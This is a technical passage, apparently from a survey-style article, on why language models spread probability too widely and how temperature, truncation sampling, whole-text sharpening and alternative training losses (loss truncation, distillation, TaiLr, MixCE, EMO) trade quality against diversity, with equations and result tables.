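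Researchers disagree about how much harm exposure bias does. *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) compared how well models continued human-written text and their own. The models did worse on their own text, but the difference was limited and didn't seem to grow during generation. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (Arora, El Asri and colleagues, 2022) concluded instead that errors accumulate and lead to poor text, and that perplexity fails to capture this. The two papers may disagree partly because they measured different things. A few derailed outputs with very high entropy can raise the average entropy a lot while barely changing an average rating of quality.

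Zucchet and Linderman compared the effects of exposure bias and the choice of divergence in a distillation experiment. They trained a small student model, Qwen3-0.6B-Base, to imitate larger teachers on maths problems, using either forward or reverse KL at each token and either the teacher's answers or the student's own as contexts. Training on the student's own answers raised the entropy slightly with either divergence, though it should have lowered it if exposure bias were the main source of the extra entropy. Switching from forward to reverse KL lowered the entropy, and this effect was two to three times as large. The results suggest that the divergence has more influence on how widely a model spreads its probability. But each condition had only one training run, and the researchers averaged entropy over whole answers, so they did not test whether either choice changes how fast it rises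 within an answer.

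## What temperature and truncation correct

Developers rarely sample from a model's unaltered probabilities. They usually lower the temperature, which sharpens the distribution at each step, or truncate the distribution, which removes its unlikely tokens. Both methods take little computation and leave the weights unchanged. They work well when the excess probability is spread thinly over thousands of bad tokens, but they don't help when it is on a few likely ones. They also suppress some text that people do write.

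### The sampling rules

Temperature sampling divides every logit by a number $T$ before the softmax, which is the same as raising every probability to the power $1/T$ and renormalising:

$$q_T(v\mid c)=\frac{e^{z_v/T}}{\sum_u e^{z_u/T}}=\frac{q(v\mid c)^{1/T}}{\sum_u q(u\mid c)^{1/T}}.$$

A temperature below 1 sharpens the distribution but leaves every token with some probability. As $T$ approaches zero, sampling approaches greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token.

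Truncation sampling keeps a set $A$ of allowed tokens, gives all others a probability of zero and renormalises:

$$q_A(v\mid c)=\frac{q(v\mid c)}{\sum_{u\in A}q(u\mid c)}\quad\text{for } v\in A.$$

The rules differ in how they choose $A$. In the table, $H(q)$ is the entropy of the model's distribution over the next token.

| Rule | Tokens it keeps |
|---|---|
| Top-k | The $k$ most probable tokens |
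| Nucleus (top-p) | The smallest set of most probable tokens whose total probability is at least $\tau$, often 0.9 or 0.95 |
| Epsilon | Tokens with $q(v)>\varepsilon$ |
| Eta | Tokens with $q(v)>\min\big(\varepsilon,\ \sqrt{\varepsilon}\,e^{-H(q)}\big)$ |
| Min-p | Tokens with $q(v)\ge m\cdot\max_u q(u)$, where $m$ is a fixed fraction |

*The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) introduced nucleus sampling because no single value of $k$ suits every context. A small $k$ makes the text bland when hundreds of words are reasonable. When only one or two are, a large $k$ lets in bad tokens, and renormalising then raises their probability. The size of the nucleus varies with the distribution, usually between one and a thousand tokens.

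### Truncation as the removal of smoothing

Hewitt and colleagues explain the success of truncation by treating a language model as a smoothed version of the true distribution. In each context they assume

$$q(v\mid c)=\lambda_c\,p(v\mid c)+(1-\lambda_c)\,u(v\mid c),$$

where $u$ is close to uniform over the vocabulary and $\lambda_c$ is close to 1. Truncation then tries to recover the support of $p$, meaning the set of tokens that people might actually write.

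The idea comes from n-gram models, which predict each word from counts of short phrases. Most possible phrases never occur in the training text, so developers add a little probability to every word to keep the log loss finite. When Hewitt and colleagues smoothed a 5-gram model with a uniform distribution, its text turned to nonsense as soon as it sampled a word that had never followed the previous four in the training text. The model had no counts for the new phrase, so it drew the next word from the uniform distribution.

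Under this assumption, a token that people never write in a given context gets all its probability from $u$, so its probability cannot be much more than $(1-\lambda_c)$ divided by the size of the vocabulary. With $\lambda_c$ at 0.8 and 50,000 tokens, the limit is about 0.000004. Any token well above this limit must be one that people write, so a good rule would keep it. Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023) also prove, in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, that a probability threshold can guarantee that every sampled token has a nonzero true probability, though the threshold may still discard many good tokens.

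Eta sampling also assumes that smoothing is weaker where entropy is higher, so it lowers its threshold when entropy is very high. With $\varepsilon=0.0003$, the threshold starts to fall at about 4.06 nats, the entropy of a choice among 58 equally likely tokens. Hewitt and colleagues call this probably their most tenuous assumption. Zucchet and colleagues' finding that the remaining KL grows with the number of good continuations suggests the opposite.

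The account is also too simple about where the excess probability goes. In Hewitt and colleagues' tests of epsilon sampling, the best values of $\varepsilon$ were between 0.0003 and 0.0009, at least 75 times the limit just calculated. Either these settings discard many good tokens, or much of the misplaced probability is on tokens that are far more likely than they would be under a uniform distribution. The partial copies in the translation experiments and the plausible wrong answers in arithmetic suggest that the second explanation is at least partly right.

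### Three good tokens and 50,000 bad ones

Suppose that, at every position, three good tokens equally share 95 per cent of the probability and 50,000 bad tokens equally share the other 5 per cent. Each bad token has a probability of one in a million, but the probability that a sample of 100 tokens contains no bad ones is $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.6 per cent.

| Rule | Probability on bad tokens | 100-token samples with no bad token |
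|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 0.6% |
| Temperature 0.9 | 1.3% | 28% |
| Temperature 0.7 | 0.02% | 98% |
| Top-k with $k=40$ | 0.004% | 99.6% |
| Nucleus with $\tau=0.96$ | 1.0% | 35% |
| Nucleus with $\tau=0.9$ | 0 | 100% |

Lowering the temperature to 0.7 works here because a good token is about 317,000 times as likely as a bad one, and raising both probabilities to the power $1/0.7$ increases that ratio to about 72 million. Holtzman and colleagues argued that temperature does not suppress the "unreliable tail" enough. In this example, whether it does depends on the temperature and the length of the sample. A temperature of 0.9 leaves a quarter of the leak, and even at 0.7 about a fifth of 1,000-token samples contain a bad token.

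Nucleus sampling removes the leak completely only if $\tau$ is no higher than the total probability of the good tokens. With $\tau = 0.96$, the three good tokens fall short of the threshold, so nucleus sampling also keeps 10,000 bad ones.

If a converged model leaks probability like this in some contexts, the entropy identity implies that its predictions in other contexts are too sharp, which balances the leak. Lowering the temperature makes those predictions worse.

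### Rare words and misplaced words

The three good tokens were easy to separate from the bad ones because they were equally likely. Suppose instead that the model gives them probabilities of 0.62, 0.29 and 0.04. Nucleus sampling with $\tau=0.9$ now discards the third along with the bad tokens. A temperature of 0.7 keeps it but reduces its probability to 1.5 per cent, below its true probability of 4.2 per cent.

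One cannot tell from the probabilities alone whether a tail consists of mistakes or of rare words that people use. If people did use the tokens in the first example's tail 5 per cent of the time, 99.4 per cent of 100-token human texts would contain at least one token that the nucleus excludes.

Hewitt and colleagues report that when a document begins with "Donald", GPT-2 large gives "Trump" a probability of 0.96. Nucleus sampling with $\tau=0.95$ therefore keeps only "Trump", so the model can never write about any other Donald. After "My name", it keeps only "is". Min-p sampling with $m=0.05$ would also keep only "Trump" after "Donald", because its threshold of 0.048 exceeds the combined probability of all other words.

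Epsilon and eta sampling keep other continuations of "Donald", but keeping unlikely words can also be a mistake. When the prompt was a list of countries and their capitals, nucleus sampling allowed only the correct capital, while the other two methods also allowed words that broke the pattern. When one word has most of the probability, the others may be rare but valid, or they may be wrong. Epsilon sampling can also remove too many words in very open contexts. After "The", nucleus sampling with GPT-2 keeps over ten thousand words, but epsilon sampling with a threshold of 0.0003 can keep at most 3,333.

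Truncating too much can make a model repeat itself, because the word that continues a repetition is often very likely. Hewitt and colleagues took the openings of 101 Wikipedia biographies, repeated the last three tokens of each five more times and had the models continue. GPT-2 large kept repeating in 47 per cent of its continuations with nucleus sampling, compared with 26 per cent with eta sampling and 23 per cent with epsilon sampling. GPT-2 XL, the largest version, repeated less with all three methods, at 27, 12 and 11 per cent respectively.

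Truncation can work better when it uses more information than the model's probabilities. Finlayson and colleagues also use the weights of the output layer, which is too narrow to represent every possible distribution. If the model's prediction minimises the log loss for its context, the true distribution must have the same average token vector as the prediction. If every distribution with that average includes a particular token, that token must have a nonzero true probability, however low the model's probability for it is. They report that their method did better than threshold rules when sampling was close to greedy.

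### Hedges between likely words

Sampling rules help least when a model splits probability among several words it scores highly. In the earlier example of replies to an invitation, the model gave "accept" 0.40, "decline" 0.40 and "hope" 0.20 in both contexts, although "decline" was almost always wrong in context A.

Truncation keeps both "accept" and "decline" because neither is in the tail. Nucleus sampling with $\tau=0.9$ changes nothing. With $\tau=0.75$ it removes "hope", the only word that is common in both contexts, and raises "decline" from 40 to 50 per cent. A temperature of 0.7 raises "decline" to 42 per cent and lowers "hope" to 16 per cent. Both rules can therefore increase the error, because they shift probability towards the words the model already rates as most probable, even when those words are wrong.

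Greedy decoding removes the hedge by always choosing the most probable answer. If context A is slightly more common, the model always accepts, which is a good choice in A but nearly always wrong in B. No rule that uses only the model's probabilities can do better in both contexts, because the model gives the same probabilities in each.

### Early measurements of quality and diversity

Holtzman and colleagues had GPT-2 large continue the openings of web pages, generating 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens with each decoding method. They argued that generated text should be about as probable under the model as human text, which is close to what Cao and colleagues later called entropy calibration. Unaltered sampling produced text that was less probable than human text and often incoherent. Beam search produced text that was too probable and tended to be repetitive. Nucleus sampling produced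 text whose probability was closest to that of human text.

A probability that is right on average does not show whether the text is as varied as human writing. Human judges don't notice missing variety either, because they see only what the model writes. Hashimoto, Zhang and Liang (2019), in *Unifying Human and Statistical Evaluation for Natural Language Generation*, therefore gave a classifier both the model's probability for each sentence and a rating of how typical 20 crowdworkers found it. Their score, HUSE, is twice the classifier's error rate in separating human sentences from the model's. It ranges from 0, when the classifier always tells them apart, to 1, when it cannot. The quality score is the same measure using only the crowdworkers' ratings, and the diversity score reflects how much adding the model's probabilities helps the classifier.

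| Task | Temperature | HUSE | Quality | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News headlines | 1.0 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.95 |
| | 0.7 | 0.26 | 0.92 | 0.34 |
| Replies on Reddit | 1.0 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| | 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.92 | 0.57 |

At a temperature of 1, nearly all the models' faults were in quality, as mass covering would predict. At 0.7, the crowdworkers' ratings hardly distinguished the model's sentences from human ones, but the combined score fell on both tasks and halved on headlines. Each comparison used only 100 human and 100 generated sentences, so small differences mean little, but the loss of diversity is large.

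This trade-off had already misled researchers looking for a replacement for maximum likelihood. Several groups had trained text generators as generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which the generator learns to fool a classifier, and reported better samples. *Language GANs Falling Short* (Caccia et al., 2018) pointed out that many of these comparisons ignored diversity. It varied the temperature of ordinary maximum-likelihood models and compared the whole range of results. At any given level of diversity, the maximum-likelihood models wrote better text than the GANs. Comparing two models at a single temperature may therefore show only how each one balances quality against diversity at that setting.

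### Which truncation rule is best

Truncating at all seems to matter more than which truncation rule one uses. Hewitt and colleagues compared the rules with MAUVE, an automatic score between 0 and 1 meant to reflect both precision and recall. The largest GPT-2 scored 0.882 with unaltered sampling and between 0.939 and 0.944 with any of four truncation rules, each tuned separately. For the smallest GPT-2, truncation raised the score from 0.589 to between 0.873 and 0.880.

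Hewitt and colleagues tested whether human readers could tell a difference in long documents. They showed readers the opening of a web page and two possible 70-token endings, each from at least 900 tokens into the text, and asked which was more likely to belong to the same page. In 294 comparisons on text from GPT-2 large, readers chose eta sampling 53 per cent of the time and nucleus sampling 40 per cent, and rated the rest equal. In a separate set of 100 comparisons, they chose the real ending 53 per cent of the time and eta sampling 42 per cent. Because readers saw only the opening and the endings, these ratings measure whether a text still fit its opening, not how varied a model's texts are.

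A more recent dispute concerns min-p. *Turning up the heat*, which introduced it, presents it as a way to get text that is both creative and coherent. *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* (2025), a critical analysis, judges such claims exaggerated. The formula gives little reason to expect a large advantage. Min-p adapts to flat distributions, as nucleus and eta sampling do, but it cuts as hard as nucleus sampling after "Donald" and does nothing about hedges.

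### What a lower temperature costs in log loss

Log loss on human text also measures diversity, since it penalises poor coverage. It is infinite for most truncated models, but it can be used to compare temperatures. Cao and colleagues used it on Qwen2.5, Llama 2 and Llama 3 models at temperatures of 1, 0.95, 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8. Each reduction in temperature lowered the entropy of generated text and raised the log loss on human text. Within a family, models of different sizes needed similar temperatures to make entropy match log loss, which fits the earlier finding that larger models drift about as much as smaller ones.

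For a converged model, the increase in log loss is unavoidable, because training has already found the best overall scale for the logits. The size of the increase depends on $V$, the average variance of the log probabilities of tokens drawn from the model. With $s=1/T$ close to 1,

$$\text{fall in entropy}\approx (s-1)\,V,\qquad \text{rise in log loss}\approx \tfrac12(s-1)^2\,V.$$

At a temperature of 0.95, the log loss rises by only about a thirty-eighth as much as the entropy falls. At 0.8, it rises by about an eighth as much. A slight reduction in temperature therefore removes entropy with little increase in log loss, but further reductions add more and more loss for the same drop in entropy. The formulas apply to predictions in human-written contexts. In generated text the entropy can fall further, because a model that samples fewer bad tokens also drifts less.

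Too little entropy also hurts text quality. When Cao and colleagues scored excerpts of generated text with MAUVE, scores fell at both ends of the entropy range.

They also tested instruction-tuned versions of the same models, which developers have trained further to follow requests. In Qwen2.5 and Llama 2, tuning lowered entropy and raised log loss, much as a lower temperature does. This may be why tuned models can write long, coherent answers even though the base models drift. Some of the largest tuned models had too little entropy. In Llama 3, tuning seemed to make calibration worse, but Cao and colleagues suspect a problem with the tokeniser settings. The rise in log loss is harder to interpret with tuning than with temperature. Tuning trains a model to write a different kind of text, so the model may predict Wikipedia articles and Reddit stories less well for reasons other than lost diversity.

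### Sharpening whole texts

Lowering the temperature at each token differs from sharpening the distribution over whole texts. Suppose a model begins with "A" 60 per cent of the time and then chooses equally among ten endings, and begins with "B" 40 per cent of the time and then always uses the same ending. Sampling each token at a temperature of 0.5, which squares the probabilities and renormalises them, raises the share of texts that begin with "A" to 69 per cent. Squaring and renormalising the probabilities of whole texts instead lowers it to 18 per cent, because each text that begins with "A" has a probability of only 0.06, while the single text that begins with "B" has 0.40.

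In general, if every text's probability is raised to a power $s$, the probability of the next token becomes

$$q_s(v\mid c)\;\propto\; q(v\mid c)^s\,\sum_{w} q(w\mid c,v)^s,$$

where $w$ runs over all the ways to finish the text after $v$. The first factor is ordinary temperature sampling with $T=1/s$. The second is large when the model is fairly sure how to continue after $v$ and small when it is not. *Sample Where You Struggle* (2026) credits Ji and colleagues with this decomposition and calls the second factor one of "future quality".

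The second factor deals with a problem that token-level rules don't address. A token such as "moon" may be fairly likely and still lead to contexts in which the model spreads probability over many continuations. Whole-text sharpening makes such tokens less likely because of what follows them, but it also penalises openings that people can finish in many good ways. If all ten endings after "A" are good wordings, cutting the probability of "A" from 60 to 18 per cent is a mistake.

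Nobody can add up the probabilities of all possible endings, so Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, use a random search. As *Reasoning with Sampling: Cutting at Decision Points* (2026) describes it, the program writes a draft, picks a point in it, rewrites everything after that point, and accepts or rejects the new version by a rule that favours more probable texts. With enough repetitions, the accepted texts follow the sharpened distribution. Karan and Du report that, with this search, a model without further training solved reasoning problems in a single attempt about as well as one trained with reinforcement learning, and sometimes better. The 2026 paper tries to make the search more efficient by rewriting from points where the model is uncertain about the next token.

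*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) later reported less encouraging results from applying the method, with $s=4$, to Qwen3-4B-Base on problems from AIME, a mathematics competition for school students. The table gives the percentage of correct attempts.

| Problems | Greedy decoding | Temperature 0.6 | Whole-text sharpening |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (30 problems) | 13.33 | 9.58 | 13.75 |
| AIME 2022–2024 (90 problems) | 11.11 | 10.00 | 10.00 |

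Whole-text sharpening was no better than greedy decoding, which needs only one pass. It also raised the share of answers that ended in repetition from 6.7 to 13.1 per cent, and the share with no final answer from 12.2 to 22.4 per cent. The second factor would be expected to favour repetition, since a model in a loop gives its continuation a very high probability. A variant that searched only at selected positions solved 24 per cent of the problems at least once in 16 attempts, compared with 30 per cent for ordinary sampling, which suggests that it lost coverage. The test shows that the original results don't hold everywhere, but it used only one small model and 120 problems, so it does not refute them.

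### Calibration without a loss of coverage

Karan and Du choose a power that gives good answers, while Braverman and colleagues choose the one that minimises log loss on human text. Cao and colleagues consider a token-by-token version of this second choice and prove that calibration need not raise the log loss.

Their adjustment follows from the formula for whole-text sharpening. When $s$ is close to 1, the sum over endings is approximately $e^{-(s-1)H}$, where $H$ is the entropy of the rest of the text. Writing $a_t$ for $s-1$ at position $t$, the adjusted probabilities are

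$$\tilde q(v\mid c)\;\propto\;\exp\big\{(1+a_t)\log q(v\mid c)-a_t\,H(\text{rest of the text}\mid c,v)\big\}.$$

The procedure starts at the last position, where nothing follows, so $a_t$ acts as an ordinary temperature. It picks the $a_t$ that minimises the log loss on human text. It then samples many endings from the adjusted model, trains a predictor of the entropy of the remaining text, and moves back one position.

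The log loss cannot rise, because the procedure chooses the best $a_t$, and $a_t=0$ would leave the model unchanged at that position. The argument for calibration resembles the proof of the entropy identity. At the best $a_t$, replacing the human token at position $t$ with one from the model barely changes the expected negative log probability of the whole text, provided the model writes everything after it. Replacing every token this way turns a human text into a generated one, so the log loss and the entropy must be almost equal.

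The proof assumes that an efficient learning method can predict the future entropy of new texts with an average error of at most $\delta$. The remaining gap between entropy and log loss is then at most about $2\delta$ per token. Cao and colleagues consider the assumption reasonable because neural networks can learn to predict almost anything, though they have not tested it here. The assumption is demanding because $\delta$ is the error in the total entropy of everything still to come. At 2.5 nats per token, the next 1,000 tokens have an entropy of 2,500 nats. Guaranteeing a gap below 0.1 nats per token would require predicting that total with an average error below 0.05 nats, or one part in 50,000. A less accurate predictor might still work well in practice, but the theorem's bound would be too loose to guarantee much.

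For texts of 1,024 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, the procedure would also need about 51 million separate predictors, each trained on data that the model has to generate by sampling many endings. Cao and colleagues suggest looking only a few tokens ahead as an approximation. The one-step correction that Braverman and colleagues tried is the simplest version of this.

Even a perfect version of the procedure would leave some overdispersion, because it would match the model's entropy to its log loss, which exceeds the data's entropy by the forward KL divergence. Entropy would no longer rise along an output, but the excess at every position would shrink only as far as the adjustment also lowered the log loss.

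## Training on text with less pressure to cover everything

Temperature and truncation act on a model that has already spread its probability too widely, but developers can also try to prevent the spread during training. Reverse KL is the obvious replacement for log loss because it heavily penalises text that people would never write, but nobody can compute it from a corpus. Researchers have therefore changed either the training text or the loss.

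### Why a corpus is not enough for reverse KL

Reverse KL is the difference between two averages over text from the model:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}[\log q(x)]-\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}[\log p(x)].$$

A program can estimate the first by sampling from the model and recording the probabilities it used. The second requires the probability that people would write each of those samples. In forward KL the average of $\log p(x)$ is a constant, but here it depends on the text the model generates.

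Suppose a model writes "The ferry was late, so we played cards in the car." Even a very large corpus may not contain this sentence, just as it lacks most sensible sentences of that length, so we can't tell from its absence whether people would write it rarely or never. Using its frequency in the corpus as its probability would not help because, as Li and Malik object, only a model that repeated its corpus would then have a finite reverse KL.

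A classifier can indirectly estimate the ratio of $p(x)$ to $q(x)$ that reverse KL needs. If it is trained on equal amounts of human and generated text and learns to tell them apart as well as possible, its probability that $x$ is human will be $p(x)/(p(x)+q(x))$, which gives the ratio. GANs also depend on such a classifier. But real classifiers are imperfect, and Ji, Ke and colleagues (2023) warn in *Tailoring Language Generation Models under Total Variation Distance* that a miscalibrated one adds a bias of unknown size.

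### Dropping the examples with the highest loss

*Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation* (Kang and Hashimoto, 2020) keeps log loss but removes part of the training text. The model first trains on everything, because at the start even good examples have a high loss. After that, training skips any example whose loss is above a cutoff, estimated as the loss that a fraction $c$ of the last 10,000 examples exceed.

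They tested this on Gigaword, a dataset where the task is to write a headline for a news article. They read 300 of the human headlines and found that 35 per cent included facts missing from the text the model is given, such as the day of the week. These headlines had an average log loss of 34.3, compared with 20.5 for the others. More than 80 per cent of the headlines with a loss above 40 included such facts, so a high loss was a useful sign of noise in this dataset.

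The method's theoretical justification uses total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions:

$$\mathrm{TV}(p,q)=\tfrac12\sum_x|p(x)-q(x)|.$$

Total variation distance ranges from 0 to 1 and measures how well the best possible classifier could tell the two distributions apart. Hashimoto and colleagues' HUSE score estimates one minus this distance. In the "moon" example, the distance is 0.5 both for the model that puts half its probability on "moon" and for the one that drops "floor". Total variation therefore penalizes leaking and missing equally, by at most 1.

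Let $p_c$ be the data after the program has removed a share $c$. Removing that share moves the distribution by at most $c$, and a standard result called Pinsker's inequality limits the distance between $p_c$ and the model. Kang and Hashimoto's proof combines the two:

$$\mathrm{TV}(p,q)\le c+\sqrt{\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(p_c\,\|\,q)}.$$

If a model cannot produce a tenth of the data, ordinary forward KL is infinite. After truncation with $c=0.1$, a model that matches the rest is guaranteed to be within 0.1 of the full data. The guarantee is much weaker for the headlines, where $c$ is 0.6.

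The table compares HUSE and its two components on headlines.

| Training and sampling | HUSE | Quality | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss, unaltered sampling | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.98 |
| Log loss, nucleus with $\tau=0.9$ | 0.32 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Log loss, beam search | 0.04 | 0.86 | 0.18 |
| GAN | 0.003 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Loss truncation, unaltered sampling | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| Loss truncation, most probable tenth of samples | 0.04 | 0.92 | 0.12 |

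Loss truncation improved quality about as much as nucleus sampling did, but lost much less diversity. Its overall gain over log loss was only 0.03, on 312 articles. Crowdworkers rated headlines chosen from the most probable tenth of its samples as better supported by the article than human headlines, at 3.79 against 3.63. Many of the human headlines contained facts that weren't in the article, which helps explain the difference.

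The method does not distinguish errors from valid text that is hard to predict. For an article about Donna Shalala wearing a moustache to promote public health, the human-written headline was "Milk on Her Lip Shalala Raises Eyebrows". Kang and Hashimoto count it among the headlines that need new facts, but it is also a joke that a good headline writer might make. By their definition of $c$, the setting of 0.6 drops 60 per cent of the examples. Even if it dropped all the unsupported headlines first, it would also drop more than a third of the supported ones.

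Loss truncation also has a problem with length, because longer texts usually have a higher total loss. When Ji and colleagues applied it to stories, it removed the long ones, and the model learned to write stories that were too short. The model's MAUVE score was 45.4 out of 100, compared with 56.4 for a model trained with ordinary log loss.

### Learning from a sharpened teacher

A developer can train on text written by another model instead of removing examples. Cha and Cho (2025), in *Why Knowledge Distillation Works in Generative Models*, train a small student by forward KL on samples from a teacher whose distribution they have sharpened. They measure precision as the average log probability of the student's samples under the true distribution, which they can calculate only because they chose that distribution. They measure recall as the average log probability of true samples under the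 student, which is the negative of the log loss.

In Cha and Cho's simplest experiment, the data came from a mixture of eight separate Gaussians and the student was a single Gaussian. When trained directly on the data, the student spread across all eight, with its peak in the nearly empty centre. Cha and Cho then fitted a teacher with four Gaussians, whose weights were 0.15, 0.26, 0.24 and 0.33. They raised these weights to the power 100 and renormalised them, which left almost all the probability on the heaviest Gaussian. A student trained on samples from this teacher covered only one part of the data. Its precision rose from −20.26 to −0.70, and its recall fell from −2.64 to −42.45.

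Cha and Cho repeated the experiment with SmolLM2, a family of small open language models. They used the 1.7-billion-parameter version as the true distribution and generated 10 million passages from it. They trained a 360-million-parameter teacher on those passages, then generated 10 million passages from the teacher at each of four temperatures. Finally, they trained 135-million-parameter students on the teacher's passages and sampled from every student at a temperature of 1.

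| Student's training text | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher at temperature 0.8 | −0.79 | −4.35 |
| Teacher at temperature 0.875 | −2.24 | −4.24 |
| Teacher at temperature 0.95 | −3.73 | −4.09 |
| Teacher at temperature 1 | −4.52 | −4.05 |
| The 1.7-billion-parameter model | −5.60 | −4.01 |

These values appear to be in nats per token. A perfect copy of the large model would have precision and recall both equal to minus the large model's entropy. That entropy can't exceed 4.01, the log loss of the directly trained student, so that student, with a precision of −5.60, wrote text much less plausible than the large model's own. But the highest precision in the table, −0.79, isn't necessarily the best. The text from that student was about as predictable as a choice between two tokens at each step, and probably far more predictable than the text it was meant to imitate.

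Sharpening can't explain the whole improvement, because a teacher sampled at temperature 1, which involves no sharpening, still raised the student's precision by about 1.1 nats, perhaps because its text was simpler and easier for a small student to learn. Cha and Cho did not compare the distilled students with the directly trained one sampled at a lower temperature. The experiment therefore shows that students inherit a teacher's narrowness, but not that distillation balances precision and recall better than lowering the sampling temperature after training.

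### What this implies for curated examples

Forward KL makes a model cover its training target, but a model with limited capacity can still put most of its probability on one answer if the target has few modes. Gu and colleagues relied on this when they trained their translation model, which generates all the words of a translation in parallel, on another model's more consistent translations.

Developers who fine-tune on curated answers benefit from the same effect. If the examples all follow one style, the model lowers its log loss by following it too. This fits the drop in entropy that Zucchet and Linderman measured after fine-tuning OLMo 2. Cha and Cho expect their explanation to extend to fine-tuning, but they tested it only on models trained from scratch.

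A human curator can keep the joke about Shalala and remove a false headline, which a teacher model that selects text by probability cannot do. A sharpened teacher discards text to which it assigns low probability, whether a typing error or a rare dialect. Curators can also remove valid variety, especially if they all prefer the same kind of answer.

Reducing the number of modes within each context may not be enough. Suppose we sharpen the data to a temperature of 0.5 for the model that could not tell two invitations apart. People who are free now accept 94 per cent of the time, and people who are away decline 94 per cent of the time. The forward-KL student averages the two, so it gives "accept" and "decline" 47 per cent each, up from 40. Its hedging gets worse because the two contexts now differ more. The hedging would disappear only if the training replies matched across both contexts, for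 example by always using the noncommittal "hope".

### Giving unlikely tokens less weight

Other methods keep all the text but reduce the influence of tokens to which the model assigns low probability. As *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (2026) explains, log loss at each position is the cross-entropy with a target that gives the observed token a probability of one. The average of these targets over the corpus is the true distribution. With other losses, however, training on one observed token at a time can lead to a different solution.

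Ji and colleagues base their method, TaiLr, on total variation distance. They first bound the distance between whole texts by a sum of distances at individual tokens. Computing those distances requires the true next-token distribution, which is unknown, so they replace it with a mixture that puts a share $\gamma$ on the observed token and the rest on the model's own prediction. The observed token alone would give an unbiased estimate, but a very noisy one in contexts with many good continuations. Adding the model's prediction reduces the noise but biases the target towards what the model already predicts.

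Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *MixCE*, want to minimise a mixture of log loss and reverse cross-entropy, which is the average of $-\log p(x)$ over text from the model. To avoid needing $p(x)$ for that text, they replace $\log p(x)$ with $p(x)$. They can then exchange the roles of the two distributions:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}[p(x)]=\sum_x q(x)\,p(x)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}[q(x)].$$

The last expression is the average probability the model assigns to human text, so a corpus is enough to estimate it. The probability of a whole text is too small to work with, so the method uses the probability of each token instead.

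The replacement loses much of what made reverse KL attractive. For text that people never write, $\log p(x)$ is minus infinity but $p(x)$ is only zero, so the severe penalty for putting probability on "moon" disappears.

Both methods end up multiplying the log-loss gradient by a weight that depends on $q$, the probability the model gives the observed token:

$$w_{\text{TaiLr}}=\frac{q}{\gamma+(1-\gamma)q},\qquad w_{\text{MixCE}}=\eta+(1-\eta)q.$$

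Here $\eta$ is the share of ordinary log loss in the mixture. When $\gamma=1$ or $\eta=0$, the weight is $q$, which is equivalent to using $-q$ as the loss.

The next table shows the effect on the earlier example, in which people write "mat", "floor" and "couch" with probabilities of 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05. The last three columns show the probabilities that a model with unlimited data and capacity would learn. The TaiLr values are calculated without the minimum weight that Ji and colleagues set to help early training.

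| Loss | Weight at $q=0.5$ | Weight at $q=0.01$ | mat | floor | couch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| TaiLr, $\gamma=0.1$ | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0 |
| MixCE, $\eta=0.1$ | 0.55 | 0.11 | 0.63 | 0.36 | 0.01 |
| $-q$ | 0.50 | 0.01 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Exact total variation and exact reverse KL would both lead this model to the true probabilities, but the versions that can be computed from a corpus do not. They take probability from "couch", a perfectly good word, just as they would from a typing error that occurred 5 per cent of the time. Zhang and colleagues accept that their reverse term alone would make a model always produce the most likely text, so they mix it with log loss.

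The best value of $\gamma$ depends on how varied the text should be. Ji and colleagues got their best results with $\gamma$ around 0.1 for translation but around 0.00001 for stories. At the lower value, TaiLr would drop only words that people use less than about once in 100,000 times in a given context.

### Results with TaiLr and MixCE

Ji and colleagues tested TaiLr on an artificial language defined by a small LSTM. Text from a model trained with log loss had a perplexity of 31.6 under the true distribution, and TaiLr lowered this to 26.9 without hurting the model's predictions of new text. The trained models had the same architecture as the source, so they had enough capacity, and TaiLr was probably correcting errors from the small sample of 10,000 texts. On real data, TaiLr raised the BLEU score for German–English translation from 34.3 to 35.1 and the MAUVE score for stories from 56.4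 to 64.6.

Zhang and colleagues measured how much worse training works when the true data probabilities are unavailable. They trained small models on artificial languages in which each word depended only on the one before, then compared the learned probabilities with the true ones using the Jensen–Shannon divergence. In the language with the largest vocabulary based on real web text, training with log loss gave a divergence of 0.0810. Mixing in the exact reverse cross-entropy reduced it to 0.0744, while the version that needs only a corpus reduced it only to 0.0794. Reverse KL alone did far worse, at 0.330.

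MixCE was also tested by fine-tuning GPT-2 models on three kinds of text. For the largest model on Wikipedia articles, training with MixCE instead of log loss raised MAUVE from 0.75 to 0.95 with unaltered sampling. It also raised perplexity on human text from 18.2 to 23.4, an increase of 0.25 nats per token. People preferred the MixCE model's text in 135 comparisons and the log-loss model's text in 85, with 95 ties. They also preferred MixCE on general web text, but not on stories.

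Much of this advantage disappeared when Zhang and colleagues used nucleus sampling and tuned it for each model. On Wikipedia articles, the largest model then scored 0.96 with log loss and 0.97 with MixCE. The best sampling threshold was 0.87 for the log-loss model and 0.99 for the MixCE model, so training with MixCE had mostly replaced the truncation that the log-loss model needed during sampling.

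### Using the similarity of words

TaiLr and MixCE do not distinguish between wrong tokens. *EMO* (Ren, Wu and Zhu, 2023) uses the earth mover distance, which is the smallest weighted total of probability that must be moved between tokens to turn one distribution into another. The weight $C(v,w)$ for moving probability between tokens $v$ and $w$ is small when the tokens are similar. It is one minus the cosine of the angle between their vectors in the output layer of a pretrained model.

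Finding the cheapest way to move the probability would take too long with a large vocabulary, so they use a simple upper bound. When the observed token is $w$, the bound is

$$\sum_v q(v)\,C(v,w).$$

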